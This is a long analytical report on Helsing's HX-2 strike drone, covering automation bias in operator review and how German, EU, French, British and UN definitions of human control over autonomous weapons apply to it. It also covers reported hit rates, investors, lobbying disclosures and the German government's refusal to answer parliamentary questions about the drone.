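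Participants in the experiments gave their own answer before they received any advice, but an HX-2 operator usually sees a target that the software has already picked out. With no earlier judgement to defend, she probably finds it easier to go along with the software than the experiments suggest.

Real software should also be right far more often than the advice in the experiments, which is good for the people on the ground but bad for the operator's vigilance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 1% of proposals were wrong, an operator who received ten every five minutes would see 120 in an hour, of which about one would be wrong. She would have 30 seconds to notice it after an hour of agreeing with nearly every proposal. Clarity's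 rule of proposing only high-confidence targets should reduce mistakes but may make the remaining ones harder to catch.

A 12-minute survey also cannot reproduce a night shift or the fear of an incoming shell. The cadets only had to tell friend from enemy, while a drone operator may have to recognise a surrendering crew or a family hiding behind a wall. An army cannot infer from these experiments how many of the AI's mistakes its operators would catch, so it would have to test the operators on the actual software.

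### What a manufacturer could publish

Helsing could show that its review step works by publishing a few figures from such tests. The overall rejection rate can mislead on its own, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were wrong. Suppose a simulator gives two crews 1,000 proposals each, 50 of them deliberately wrong, and both crews reject 70. The first crew rejects 40 wrong proposals and 30 right ones, so it catches 80% of the mistakes and is an effective safeguard. The second rejects 5 wrong proposals and 65 right ones, so it catches only 10% of the mistakes, too few to be effective.

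| Figure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | Whether operators ever overrule the AI | A low rate can mean good software or careless approval |
| Planted errors caught | Whether operators notice mistakes | The planted errors may be too obvious |
| Correct proposals rejected | Whether operators trust the AI too little | Some rejections may have good military reasons |
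| Decision time for right and wrong proposals | Whether operators slow down when something looks odd | Experienced operators may be fast and accurate |
| All of these at high workload and late in a shift | When the review stops working | A simulator is less stressful than combat |

Clarity records each decision. If it also stores the time and the rejected proposals, an army could already calculate rejection rates and decision times from ordinary use. Measuring how many errors operators catch would require tests with known answers.

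Armies have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, because knowing which decoys fool the software would help an enemy. But Helsing could publish overall figures from a simulator without revealing which pictures caused the mistakes. It could also use the simulator to test Reil's pauses, by giving the same proposals to two groups of operators, one with the pauses and one without, and comparing how many of the planted errors each group catches.

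## What German and European rules mean by human control

The German government also promises that people will keep control of weapons, and as a large customer it can require this of Helsing in its contracts. But since 2020 it has broadened what counts as human control. Under the defence ministry's current rules, a drone that attacks without anyone's approval can still count as being under human control. Simon Brünjes described a stricter standard when he said that a person must approve each attack by a Helsing drone.

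### Three official answers

In a 2020 answer to written questions from the Left Party (printed paper 19/19638), the German government wrote that a human must continue to decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon "with its limits and conditions". In particular, the decision to use lethal force and the responsibility for it had to stay with a human. In *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, Eckert (2026) treats this as a fairly clear position that the government has since loosened.

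The 2020 answer allowed more than it seems to. A commander who lets a drone attack tanks in a certain area for one hour has arguably decided to use lethal force and set the limits and conditions of that use. Still, most readers would take a "decision to use lethal force" to mean the decision to attack a particular target.

In 2024 the AfD asked whether the Helsing drones that Germany was financing for Ukraine were lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in January 2025 that states had not agreed on a definition, but that it did not consider the drones to be LAWS (*Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine*, answer 21). It reserves the term for fully autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control, and it rejects such weapons.

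Very few weapons are completely beyond human control, because somebody usually chooses when and where to launch them. By this standard, the Helsing drones would not be LAWS even if they picked out a tank by themselves instead of waiting for an operator's approval. The German government kept the drones' technical abilities secret, so outsiders could check its answer against the definition but not against what the drones can do. It also wrote that Ukraine is responsible for using the drones lawfully, so nobody in the German government would have to answer for a mistaken strike.

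In April 2026 the German government sorted weapons into three classes (Bundestag printed paper 21/5169, answer 18): weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and international rules for those with autonomous functions.

The government gave no examples and did not explain where one class ends and the next begins. The HX-2 almost certainly belongs among the weapons with autonomous functions under human control, but so would a drone that searches for tanks on its own for an hour after a soldier launches it. The classification does not distinguish weapons by whether a person approves the target, which is the difference that matters most to Helsing's commitment.

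### Control without interaction

The defence ministry (BMVg) went further in its AI concept for the German armed forces (Bundeswehr), *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which took effect on 9 April. The concept distinguishes human control from human interaction. People take part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires such interaction. How much is necessary depends on the situation, and the ministry expects that less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

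There are good reasons for this. If six missiles approached a frigate at once, a sailor who had to study and approve each target could lose the ship, and destroying a missile is unlikely to kill civilians. But civilians can also be in danger at sea, as they were when the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

The ministry also lists the conditions for human control that Germany and France jointly support. People must be suitably trained and understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it. They must be able to assess its reliability, set the rules for its use and take responsibility for the results. They must carry out the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires for new weapons, and keep the weapon within a responsible chain of command. They must also give the weapon a precise mission, including the objective, target types, duration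 and area.

These conditions require a person to approve the type of target, but not the particular target. The ministry also sets no maximum area or duration. Suppose one unit sends an HX-2 to attack any tank within a square 10 kilometres on each side, for up to two hours. Another unit approves one tank and allows the drone to follow it for 60 seconds and no further than 200 metres. Both missions are precise, but the first lasts 120 times as long and covers about 800 times as much ground. That ground might include several villages that nobody has looked at.

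Elsewhere in the concept, the ministry writes that people keep control of "critical decisions" and that AI supports decisions instead of making them. Helsing uses almost the same words about its drones. The ministry's statement is hard to reconcile with attacks that need no human interaction, unless the critical decision is whether to launch the weapon.

The ministry adds that its ethical principles must take account of how people's moral preferences change in crises and conflicts. This resembles the exception Brünjes made for a full-scale war with Russia or China. If a customer and a supplier both expect their standards to change in a war, they are unlikely to hold each other to their peacetime standards once one starts.

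The concept may also weaken one of the outside pressures on Helsing, the demand of Western armed forces for a human in the loop. Germany's rules no longer require one in every case. The Bundeswehr could still require one for the HX-2, and at Rūdninkai a person was supposed to keep final control, but the ministry could drop the requirement for some missions without changing its policy.

A company's published principles can help it win German contracts. When it commissions AI systems, the German defence ministry (BMVg) prefers companies that hold a national, EU or NATO certificate and commit to legal and ethical standards. It also wants proof that the systems it buys comply with NATO's principles for responsible AI, because a supplier's design choices could otherwise leave nobody responsible for the results. The AI systems must pass a conformity check before they enter service and again after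 any major change. A software update that let the HX-2 attack without approval ought to count as a major change, although the ministry does not give this example.

### The ship and the suppressive fire

When CORRECTIV asked the ministry when a weapon might act without further human involvement, it gave two examples, which Eckert reported in September 2026.

In one of them, a person activates a ship's defence system, which then fights off incoming missiles, drones and attack boats by itself. This is the easier case to defend, because the system is protecting the ship against fast attackers already on their way. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades. Attack boats are a harder case than missiles, because they carry people and can look like fishing boats.

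The other example is suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue soldiers who have been cut off. Suppressive fire forces enemy soldiers to take cover so that the other side can move. The targets are people, and the soldiers waiting for rescue may be close to them. The software decides little if a commander marks a trench and a machine gun sweeps it automatically, but if drones have to find the enemy positions themselves, the software selects people to shoot at in a confused situation. The ministry did not specify which it meant.

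A ministry spokeswoman told CORRECTIV that the decision to use military force remains with a human. The government wrote almost the same thing in 2020, but the ministry now applies it to cases in which a human decides to start the mission and the weapon carries out the rest. When CORRECTIV asked which steps in the kill chain a person must decide, the spokeswoman did not specify any and said that the ministry could not define human control in general terms.

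### The legal opinion for the Bundestag

Nicole Gohlke, a Left Party member of the Bundestag, asked the parliament's research service what the law of war requires of human control over weapons with autonomous functions. The service completed its answer, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), on 6 November. The press reported on it on 24 November, two days after members of parliament had watched the HX-2 at Rūdninkai. The service writes such opinions for individual members, and they do not represent the Bundestag's view or bind the government.

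The researchers start with three duties that apply to every attack. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions to avoid that harm. According to Monroy, the researchers think these duties belong to the people responsible, who cannot pass them on to a machine.

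The Bundestag study on autonomous weapons finds nothing unlawful about autonomous functions as such. In passages quoted by Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, it states that an attack must comply with the law of war whether a human or a machine decided on it. The law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in. How much human involvement is necessary depends mainly on the state of the technology and how well the particular weapon performs.

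They object to software that identifies and selects targets without a person. Monroy reports that they think this cannot currently be done lawfully. Deciding whether a person or object is a legitimate target takes "a contextual understanding" that algorithms do not have.

For the HX-2, the problem is smaller with tanks than with most other targets. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, so recognising one correctly settles much of whether it may be attacked. A civilian lorry becomes a legitimate target when an army uses it to carry ammunition, but that use can't be identified from the lorry's shape. Even with a tank, somebody has to notice a surrendering crew and weigh the value of destroying the vehicle against the danger to a family in the house behind it, which image recognition cannot do.

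According to the opinion, the law does not require a human at any particular step, yet selecting targets without a human is unlawful. These statements are consistent if the law requires only a result, and current software cannot achieve that result alone. The opinion would then support human approval only as long as software is worse than people at judging context. A manufacturer whose software could do this reliably would have a legal argument for removing the operator.

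### When the link fails

The researchers also write that human control does not automatically end when a weapon loses its data link and nobody can stop its attack. They describe conditions that others have proposed for such cases. In the stricter version, the weapon may attack only a specific target that somebody identified beforehand, not anything that fits a general profile. It may operate alone only within an extremely small area and for an extremely short time. If the time runs out or the weapon leaves the area, it must switch itself off or return to base.

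An HX-2 could meet these conditions if it lost its link 3 kilometres from a tank that the operator had just confirmed. It would be following one identified target for only a short time, since it could reach the tank in as little as 49 seconds. But it would also need limits on time and distance, and it is not known whether the HX-2 has them. If the drone lost its link before finding a tank and then attacked the first one it recognised, it would be using a general profile and would fail the strict test.

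The researchers also describe a looser view, in which a weapon may operate without constant supervision and even choose between possible attacks. This is acceptable if its choices are limited in time and space, events in the area are sufficiently predictable, and the people in charge can tell beforehand that the attack will probably comply with the law. An HX-2 searching an empty training area for tanks could meet these conditions. Near the front in Ukraine, where Brünjes saw targets close to kindergartens, it would be much harder to predict what the drone would encounter.

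News reports differed on what the opinion meant for the new German drones. Monroy wrote that it raised doubts about whether the government had kept its promise of human control. Gohlke told the newspaper nd that anyone who buys drones able to attack without a radio link "knowingly accepts breaches of international law". Wiegold replied that the opinion deals with autonomous weapons in general and that strike drones like the Bundeswehr's are comparatively unproblematic by its standards. He quoted Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, who sees no control problem if soldiers use these drones correctly. Wiegold disclosed that he and Sauer co-host a podcast.

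Wiegold is right that the researchers do not condemn strike drones, and Gohlke's statement goes further than their opinion. A drone that completes an approved attack without a link to its operator can be lawful. But Sauer's conclusion holds only if the drone is used correctly, and an army would have to define correct use as attacking a target that somebody has already identified. Monroy has a point about drones that choose their own targets, as the HX-2 technically could.

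### How far the opinion contradicts the government

The researchers and the government agree more than the headlines suggested. Both accept autonomous functions in principle and expect the necessary human involvement to vary. The opinion has a section on the defence ministry's guidelines. Monroy attributes a sentence about air combat and the sea to the researchers, but the wording is the ministry's.

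The ministry and the researchers disagree about attacks in which software selects the target. The ministry allows them in some circumstances if people have set the type of target, the area and the duration. The researchers think present software cannot select targets lawfully without human intervention, although that intervention might include strict limits set in advance. The two positions are close for a missile over the open sea, because there is little context to understand. They are furthest apart on suppressive fire, where a machine might have to distinguish a fighting soldier from a wounded one.

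In mid-November the government told the Bundestag that armed unmanned systems are subject to the same international and constitutional rules as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). The researchers would agree, but the same rules can require different things of different weapons. For example, a soldier using a weapon that chooses its own targets has to ask whether it can recognise a surrender, which is unnecessary with a rifle because the soldier chooses whom to shoot.

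### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act does not apply to the HX-2 because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators justified the exemption by saying that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force, but international law has no specific rule on autonomous weapons.

The act's rules for high-risk systems require a company that sells software for sorting job applications to design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Because of the exemption, this duty does not apply to a company that sells strike drones, although Helsing describes the problem of automation bias in its ethics statement.

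The exemption has limits. In a legal assessment from January 2025 that is now part of its AI concept, the BMVg warns that the EU's highest court has read similar exceptions narrowly. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so software is not exempt just because the armed forces use it. The HX-2 has no civilian purpose, but Clarity might lose the exemption if Helsing sold a version to the police for searching large amounts of data.

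The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, has a more specific rule. The 2021 regulation that established the fund bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out "strikes against humans". Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures can still receive money. *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs, 2021) pointed out that agreement on human control matters for the fund.

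This clause covers selection as well as engagement, which makes it stricter than the German list of conditions. But it requires only that human control be possible, so a drone whose approval step a soldier can switch off still meets it. The phrase "strikes against humans" is also ambiguous, since a strike aimed at a tank usually kills its crew. And the clause is a condition for receiving EU money, so it does not stop a company from using money from investors or a national government to develop a weapon that fails to meet it.

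The European Parliament has taken the strictest view among the EU institutions. In a 2018 resolution, it called for a binding international ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. Because the control must cover individual targets, approving a whole class of targets would not be enough. In 2021 the Parliament added that lethal autonomous weapons should be a last resort and lawful only under human control. That position is harder to follow, because a weapon under such control would not be autonomous by the 2018 definition. Neither resolution binds a government or a company.

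### France and Britain

France and Britain have also tested the HX-2, so their rules could affect how Helsing configures it. France shares Germany's list of conditions for human control but defines banned weapons differently. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from lethal weapons that include some autonomy. It counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the weapon can change its own rules of operation and act without an assessment by the military command.

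The German defence ministry (BMVg) has a different definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which it agreed with the foreign ministry. A weapon counts as one only if it is designed primarily to use lethal force exclusively against people. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own condition, judge the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the outcome and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

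A weapon falls outside the German definition if it lacks any one of these features. The HX-2 is designed mainly to attack vehicles and other military equipment, so it would not be a LAWS even if it chose every target itself. A drone that targeted only soldiers would also fall outside the definition if it did not learn from its attacks. The French definition applies whether the target is a person or a tank, but few known weapons would meet it either, because a drone can search for and choose targets without changing the rules it follows.

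Britain has avoided a definition, declining to adopt one after a House of Lords committee urged it to in 2023. The defence ministry's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. In practice, this is close to the German position, but Britain has been more sceptical of new treaties and has argued that existing law is sufficient, while Germany says it wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

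### Geneva in 2026

An agreed international definition would make these national differences less important. In Geneva, experts from states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had a mandate from 2024 to 2026 to prepare possible rules. According to the Bundestag's research service, the approach under discussion was for states to ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict others by limiting their targets, area, duration and scale of use.

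The experts agreed on a final text in September 2026. According to Monroy, they described a LAWS as a weapon with technical components that can identify, choose and lethally attack a target without needing a person. This definition is much broader than the German ministry's because the weapon does not have to learn or be aimed only at people, and it does not matter whether a human launched it.

The text is not binding. Fersen (2026) writes in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, a commentary for the German discussion group Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night. The United States wanted more freedom over how people exercise their judgement. The head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that changes in the final hours had considerably weakened three years of work, including the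 definition and the protections for civilians.

In Geneva, Germany worked with France to commit all the CCW states to conditions for human control. But it also argued, Eckert reports, that a person does not need permanent direct control of a weapon. That position fits the Bundeswehr's AI concept and would protect weapons that Germany is already buying.

The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, for which the September text could have been the starting point. The 128 member states decide by consensus, and the research service had considered a new binding protocol unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. During the week of the conference, Marxsen (2026) noted in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states had failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or regulate AI in weapons. He called on Germany to push hard for international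 rules and argued that human control still needs a more precise definition.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. A treaty without the United States and Russia could still bind Germany and other European customers of Helsing, although these countries would be reluctant to accept limits that Russia ignored.

### The HX-2 under each definition

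The table applies these definitions to two invented missions. In both, the HX-2 loses its link and then hits a tank. In the first, the operator confirmed that particular tank before the link failed. In the second, the operator approved any tank in a certain area, and the link failed before the drone found one. The first matches how Helsing and its users describe the drone, but no public evidence shows that an HX-2 has flown the second kind of mission. "Pass" means that, under the definition, the mission is human-controlled or the drone is not an autonomous weapon of the kind it describes.

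| Definition | What matters | Operator confirmed this tank | Operator approved any tank in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| German government, 2020 | Whether a person decided to use lethal force | Pass | Doubtful |
| German government, 2025 and April 2026 | Whether the weapon is completely beyond human control | Pass | Pass |
| BMVg, conditions for human control | Whether people set the target type, area and duration | Pass | Pass |
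| BMVg, definition of LAWS | Whether the weapon is meant only for people, acts without any human influence and learns | Pass | Pass |
| Bundestag research service, working definition of LAWS | Whether a person directs or confirms each attack | Pass | Fail |
| Strict lost-link conditions in the same opinion | Whether the drone is limited to one identified target, a small area and a short time | Pass, if the limits are tight | Fail |
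| CCW experts, September 2026 | Whether the weapon can identify, select and engage a target by itself | Depends on the meaning of "can" | Fail |
| European Defence Fund, 2021 | Whether control over selection and engagement is possible in strikes against humans | Pass | Probably pass |
| European Parliament, 2018 | Whether a person controls the selection of individual targets | Pass | Fail |
| French ethics committee, 2021 | Whether the weapon can change its own rules and act without the command | Pass | Pass |
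| British defence ministry, 2022 | Whether human involvement suits the context | Pass | Pass, if the limits suit the context |

The definitions differ most over the second mission. Under the German ministry's definition, the operator exercises control by setting the limits before launch, whereas the European Parliament's definition also requires a person to choose the individual tank. If the drone hits a tank that nobody has seen, the weapon was under human control by the ministry's definition but not by the Parliament's.

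The CCW description leaves open whether a weapon's abilities or its use should count. If "can" means technically feasible, the HX-2 could be a LAWS even if operators confirm every target. If it refers to the drone as Helsing delivers it, with an approval step that the user cannot remove, the HX-2 would not be a LAWS. If soldiers can switch the approval step off, the drone would fall somewhere in between, and the step could then determine its legal category as well as what happens on the battlefield.

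The German definition of LAWS has the opposite effect. The HX-2 falls outside it in both missions mainly because the drone is built to attack vehicles, which is unrelated to how much control its operator has. Readers therefore learn very little about where in the process a person decides when the government says that a Helsing drone is not a LAWS.

Brünjes's promise that a person approves each attack is stricter than the German conditions. If Helsing wrote this promise into a contract that also required the operator to have seen the particular target and limited how long the approval lasts, the HX-2 would pass nearly every test in the table. If the promise were only of "human control", the Bundeswehr could order the second mission without Helsing or the government breaking its word.

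## What journalists and parliament have been able to establish

Outsiders have not been able to establish whether a soldier can switch off the HX-2's approval step, or what the drone does if it loses its link before anyone has approved a target. Journalists have learned a good deal about who finances Helsing and how often its drones hit their targets, but much less about who decides on each attack. Members of the Bundestag asked the government about that directly, and it declined to answer.

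### Investors, musicians and lobbyists

In June 2025 Daniel Ek's investment firm led a €600 million funding round for Helsing, alongside Saab and several venture capital firms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek leads $690m+ funding round*. Within weeks the American band Deerhoof announced it would take its music off Spotify. Xiu Xiu and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard followed, and in September Massive Attack asked its label to do the same.

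The musicians objected that money from their songs was helping to pay for AI weapons. The connection is real but indirect, since Ek owes his fortune to Spotify but invested through his own firm. Spotify pointed out that it and Helsing are separate companies. Helsing denied that its technology was in use in wars other than Ukraine's. The protests made Helsing known to many people who don't follow defence. However, they concerned whether anyone should finance such weapons, and revealed nothing new about how the weapons work.

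In January 2026, CORRECTIV published an investigation into the rise of German arms start-ups, including Helsing and Stark. In April it published another on the German companies helping to speed up and automate the kill chain. Eckert mentions the April investigation in his September report on the government's broader idea of human control. IMI (2026) credits the Financial Times and CORRECTIV with drawing attention to the main investors, Ek at Helsing and the American billionaire Peter Thiel at Stark.

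Politicians worried mostly about Thiel's stake in Stark. Sara Nanni, the Greens' spokeswoman on security policy, said the strategic importance of the drone contracts called for careful vetting of investor risks, according to AFP's *German drone deal under scrutiny over Thiel stake in start-up* (2026). Ek attracted no comparable attention in parliament.

IMI also looks at Helsing's hires. Johannes Boie, a former editor-in-chief of the tabloid Bild, became its head of marketing and communications in August 2025. The Süddeutsche Zeitung noted that, a few months later, Helsing came off very well in a Bild report on drone tests in which a Stark drone had missed its target several times. This is no evidence that Boie influenced the report, and Stark has connections too, since it hired a former Social Democratic member of the Bundestag as a senior vice-president.

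Helsing has declared very little lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. In its entry in the public Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the company reported lobbying costs of no more than €10,000 for 2025. It put the staff time at 0.01 of a full-time post, or about 20 hours a year, and listed no law or regulation it was trying to change.

These figures seem low for a company whose drones the government was paying for and whose founders often comment on defence policy. They may still be correct, because an arms company's contract talks with its customer may not count as lobbying. They also show how little the register reveals about a company that deals with the state mainly as a supplier.

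### Whether the drones hit their targets

In April 2025, Bloomberg reported complaints from former employees, investors and military experts that Helsing's drones were overpriced and its software was faulty, according to *Helsing (company)*. The accusations became more specific the following winter.

On 19 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders after problems with the HX-2 in frontline tests. Bloomberg's evidence included a November 2025 presentation by a unit that reports to a general in the German defence ministry. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said the drone had trouble taking off and lacked some of the AI components for autonomous control. In a passage that IMI quotes, three of the sources said jamming near the front had cut the connection between Helsing's drones and their operators.

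Helsing (2026) replied the same day, calling the reporting misleading. It wrote that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. It also said that Ukraine had approved the drone for frontline use, and that military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya had produced hit rates at or very close to 100%. It did not address the missing AI components or the lost connections.

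Bloomberg's sources counted the missing components among the HX-2's problems. If Ukraine did not want the drone's automatic target recognition, as Simon Brünjes had said six months earlier, Helsing may have left software out as a precaution, but the company did not say this in its statement.

Nine days later the newspaper Die Welt reported on a Ukrainian unit's experience with the drones. About 40% of the unit's missions ended in a hit or a near miss. Nearly one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or technical defects, and about 15% were shot down or failed because of faulty target tracking. IMI quotes these figures, which leave about a quarter of the missions unexplained. When Helsing's staff came to help at the front, several more drones crashed immediately after leaving the catapult. According to a soldier in the unit, whom the paper called Jura, the developers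 later described the experience as a "cold shower".

Politico then obtained figures from inside the German defence ministry. The HX-2 succeeded in five of 14 evaluated missions, or 36%, according to Politico's report, which ECCI reprinted as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Most of the losses, according to the ministry's data, were due to problems with the drone itself, including unstable video, limits in acquiring targets and rigid sensor systems. Helsing replied that Ukraine had used only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat are normal.

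Helsing is right that 14 missions are too few to give a precise hit rate. If each mission had the same chance of success, independently of the others, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 13% to 65%. But the sample is large enough to show that the trial results were not a reliable guide to performance at the front. A drone that hit 90% of the time would have about one chance in 800,000 of hitting five times or fewer in 14 attempts. Either combat was far harder than the trials, or the drones were worse than the ones Helsing had tested, or both.

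The company also cited the frontline test deployment as proof that the drone was reliable, while arguing that the deployment was too small to judge the drone by. Ukraine could sensibly approve a promising drone after a few flights, but its approval would then also be weak evidence of how well the drone works.

DW accompanied a Ukrainian crew with an HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, which the unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, said happens occasionally with this type. The crew launched the drone on the second attempt but had to abort the flight because of cloud. It hit a truck on its next mission, after the reporter had left.

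Karpyuk still wanted to work with the HX-2, which he considered faster and more agile than the Russian Lancet. He said the older HF-1 had also done badly until Helsing responded to the soldiers' criticism, and had since hit more than half its targets in the area. The soldiers knew of other faults in the HX-2 but did not want to make them public. Helsing did not answer when asked in late April for the HX-2's current hit rate.

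Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave a more favourable figure, telling the state outlet UNITED24 Media that about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their target, according to Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Soldiers speaking to state media in wartime have reason to praise a weapon that an ally is paying for, but their figure could also reflect real improvements.

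| Reported by | Evidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helsing, January 2026 | Military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | At or close to 100% |
| Die Welt, January 2026 | One Ukrainian unit's experience | About 40%, including near misses |
| Politico, February 2026 | German ministry data on 14 HX-2 missions | 36% |
| DW, July 2026 | A senior sergeant near Pokrovsk | Over 50%, for the HF-1 only |
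| UNITED24 Media | Soldiers of the 59th Brigade | About 80% |

The rates are not directly comparable. Die Welt counts near misses as successes, and a unit that counts only the drones that take off will report a higher success rate than one that also counts failed launches. Politico could not establish whether the drones in Ukraine were the version Germany planned to buy, and Helsing declined to say, citing confidentiality clauses.

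### Why a failed strike is also an ethical problem

Most of this reporting is about how well the drones work, but the faults also affect human control. If terminal guidance fails, the operator has to steer the drone into the target by hand, using the video from its camera. A person then controls the attack until the end, which is more human control than Helsing promises. But an operator steering a fast drone with an unstable picture will aim less accurately than working software would, and has little attention left to notice civilians near the target. Greater human control can therefore reduce the precision that Helsing also promises.

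To destroy 20 trucks at the hit rate in the ministry's data, a unit would need about 56 drones, of which 36 would fail. At the 80% hit rate that the 59th Brigade reported, it would need 25, of which five would fail. Many failures happen at launch, where the danger is mainly to the crew, but a drone that gets lost 40 kilometres behind the front still carries a warhead. The published hit rates don't show where the failed drones came down.

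A hit rate also doesn't distinguish between a drone that misses a tank and one that hits the wrong vehicle. "Limits in target acquisition" could mean that the software failed to find a truck, which wastes a drone, or that it misidentified a bus as a truck. An army that wants to protect civilians needs to count these two errors separately.

The usual remedy for lost connections is to let the drone do more by itself. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to the enemy's constantly changing electronic warfare. If it succeeds, the drone will depend less on its operator, which is in effect what customers are asking for when they complain only about hit rates.

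### What reporters have seen of human control

The best journalistic evidence on this point comes from DW's visit, during which the pilot Black said he confirms each target before the drone flies on by itself. He had no obvious reason to invent this, although his crew was in regular contact with the manufacturer through a support chat.

But the DW reporter did not see an operator confirm a strike. Cloud ended the mission she attended, and the video of the later hit came from a reconnaissance drone, so it shows the truck, not the operator's screen. Black's crew was trying to cut Russian supply routes, and confirmation matters more with such targets because a supply truck looks much like a civilian one.

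An earlier report in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung described the opposite of what Black told DW. According to the report, as AfD members of parliament paraphrased it in questions to the government, Helsing's drone compares what it sees with stored data and dives on a military target without any further order. The report was about the 4,000 HF-1 drones that Germany was then financing for Ukraine. The members of parliament wanted to know whether the description was accurate or a misunderstanding of terminal guidance.

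### The answers the government refused

In January 2025, the German government answered 21 questions from the AfD (printed paper 20/14564). Two of them directly concerned Helsing's commitment. In question 10, the AfD asked whether the drones could rank several possible targets and choose between them, and by what criteria. In question 18, it asked whether an attack could be called off before the drone reached its target, and whether a person or the software would make that decision.

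The government refused to answer either question, or others about the drones' weight, the data used to train the software, the soldiers' training, the location of the servers and the use of combat data for updates. It said of all seven that the answers would reveal Ukraine's military capabilities and that Russia might attack or sabotage the sites. In its introduction, the government also cited a confidentiality agreement with Ukraine, the companies' trade secrets and a 2014 Constitutional Court ruling on arms exports.

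The case for secrecy is serious. If Russian commanders knew that a drone prioritises air-defence vehicles over trucks, they could build decoys to match. If they knew it abandons its attack when it loses its connection, they would have even more reason to invest in jamming. An answer given to satisfy curiosity in Berlin could get people killed. The soldiers near Pokrovsk made the same judgement when they withheld details of some of the HX-2's faults.

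This reasoning fits some of the questions much better than others. Russia could obviously use the address of a server, but it would gain far less from learning that a person, not the software, decides whether to abort an attack. Half a year later, Brünjes of Helsing talked to journalists about how the HF-1 behaves under jamming, which is close to what the government would not discuss with parliament.

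Instead of publishing an answer, the government can classify it and deposit it in the Bundestag's secure reading room, where members may read it but not quote it. The government did not offer this in its reply.

Where the government did respond, it mostly denied responsibility. It said it could not explain why Ukraine had chosen Helsing, because the contract was between Ukraine and the company. It also said that no German authority had taken part in programming the software and that it knew of no accidents that had endangered bystanders. It declined responsibility for any strike on a hospital.

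The German government held that parliament's right to information covers only matters within the government's own responsibility, even though German taxpayers paid for the drones. That position is legally defensible, but it left a gap in oversight. The Ukrainian parliament might have asked instead, but it was sitting under martial law and the country urgently needed the weapons. Helsing's promise of human control went unexamined in both countries during the months when its drones were first used in the war.

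### The vote in February 2026

The gap should have narrowed once Germany bought the drones for itself. CORRECTIV's *The New German War Machine* (2025) reports that the German government had categorically ruled out using such weapons as late as 2022. The ministry's position then changed. An internal procurement list that CORRECTIV obtained included €700 million for strike drones from the Israeli company Elbit, while tests of drones from two German start-ups and Rheinmetall were under way.

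The ministry announced its first test contracts for strike drones in April 2025, during negotiations to form a new government. IMI complained that the ministry had decided alone, without parliament. The larger purchase did need parliament's consent, because the Bundestag has to approve every military contract above €25 million.

The fault reports of January 2026 came a month before that vote and made little difference. Two days after the Bloomberg article, Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported that members of parliament responsible for defence saw no risk to the purchase. Two officials told Politico that the ministry was taking the data from Ukraine into account, while the ministry declined to comment.

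According to the tender that Politico saw, Germany would pay Helsing €267.7 million for 4,350 HX-2s with simulators, training equipment and accessories, with 15% due in advance. That is about €61,500 per drone, although the price also covers warheads, software, ground stations and support. A year earlier, the government had refused to state the cost of Ukraine's 4,000 drones because that would have revealed the price of each one.

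The contract included options for up to 20,000 more drones. Some lawmakers complained that details of unit costs, quantities and these options were blacked out in the documents they received, according to *Peter Thiel ties put major German military drone deal on shaky ground* (2026).

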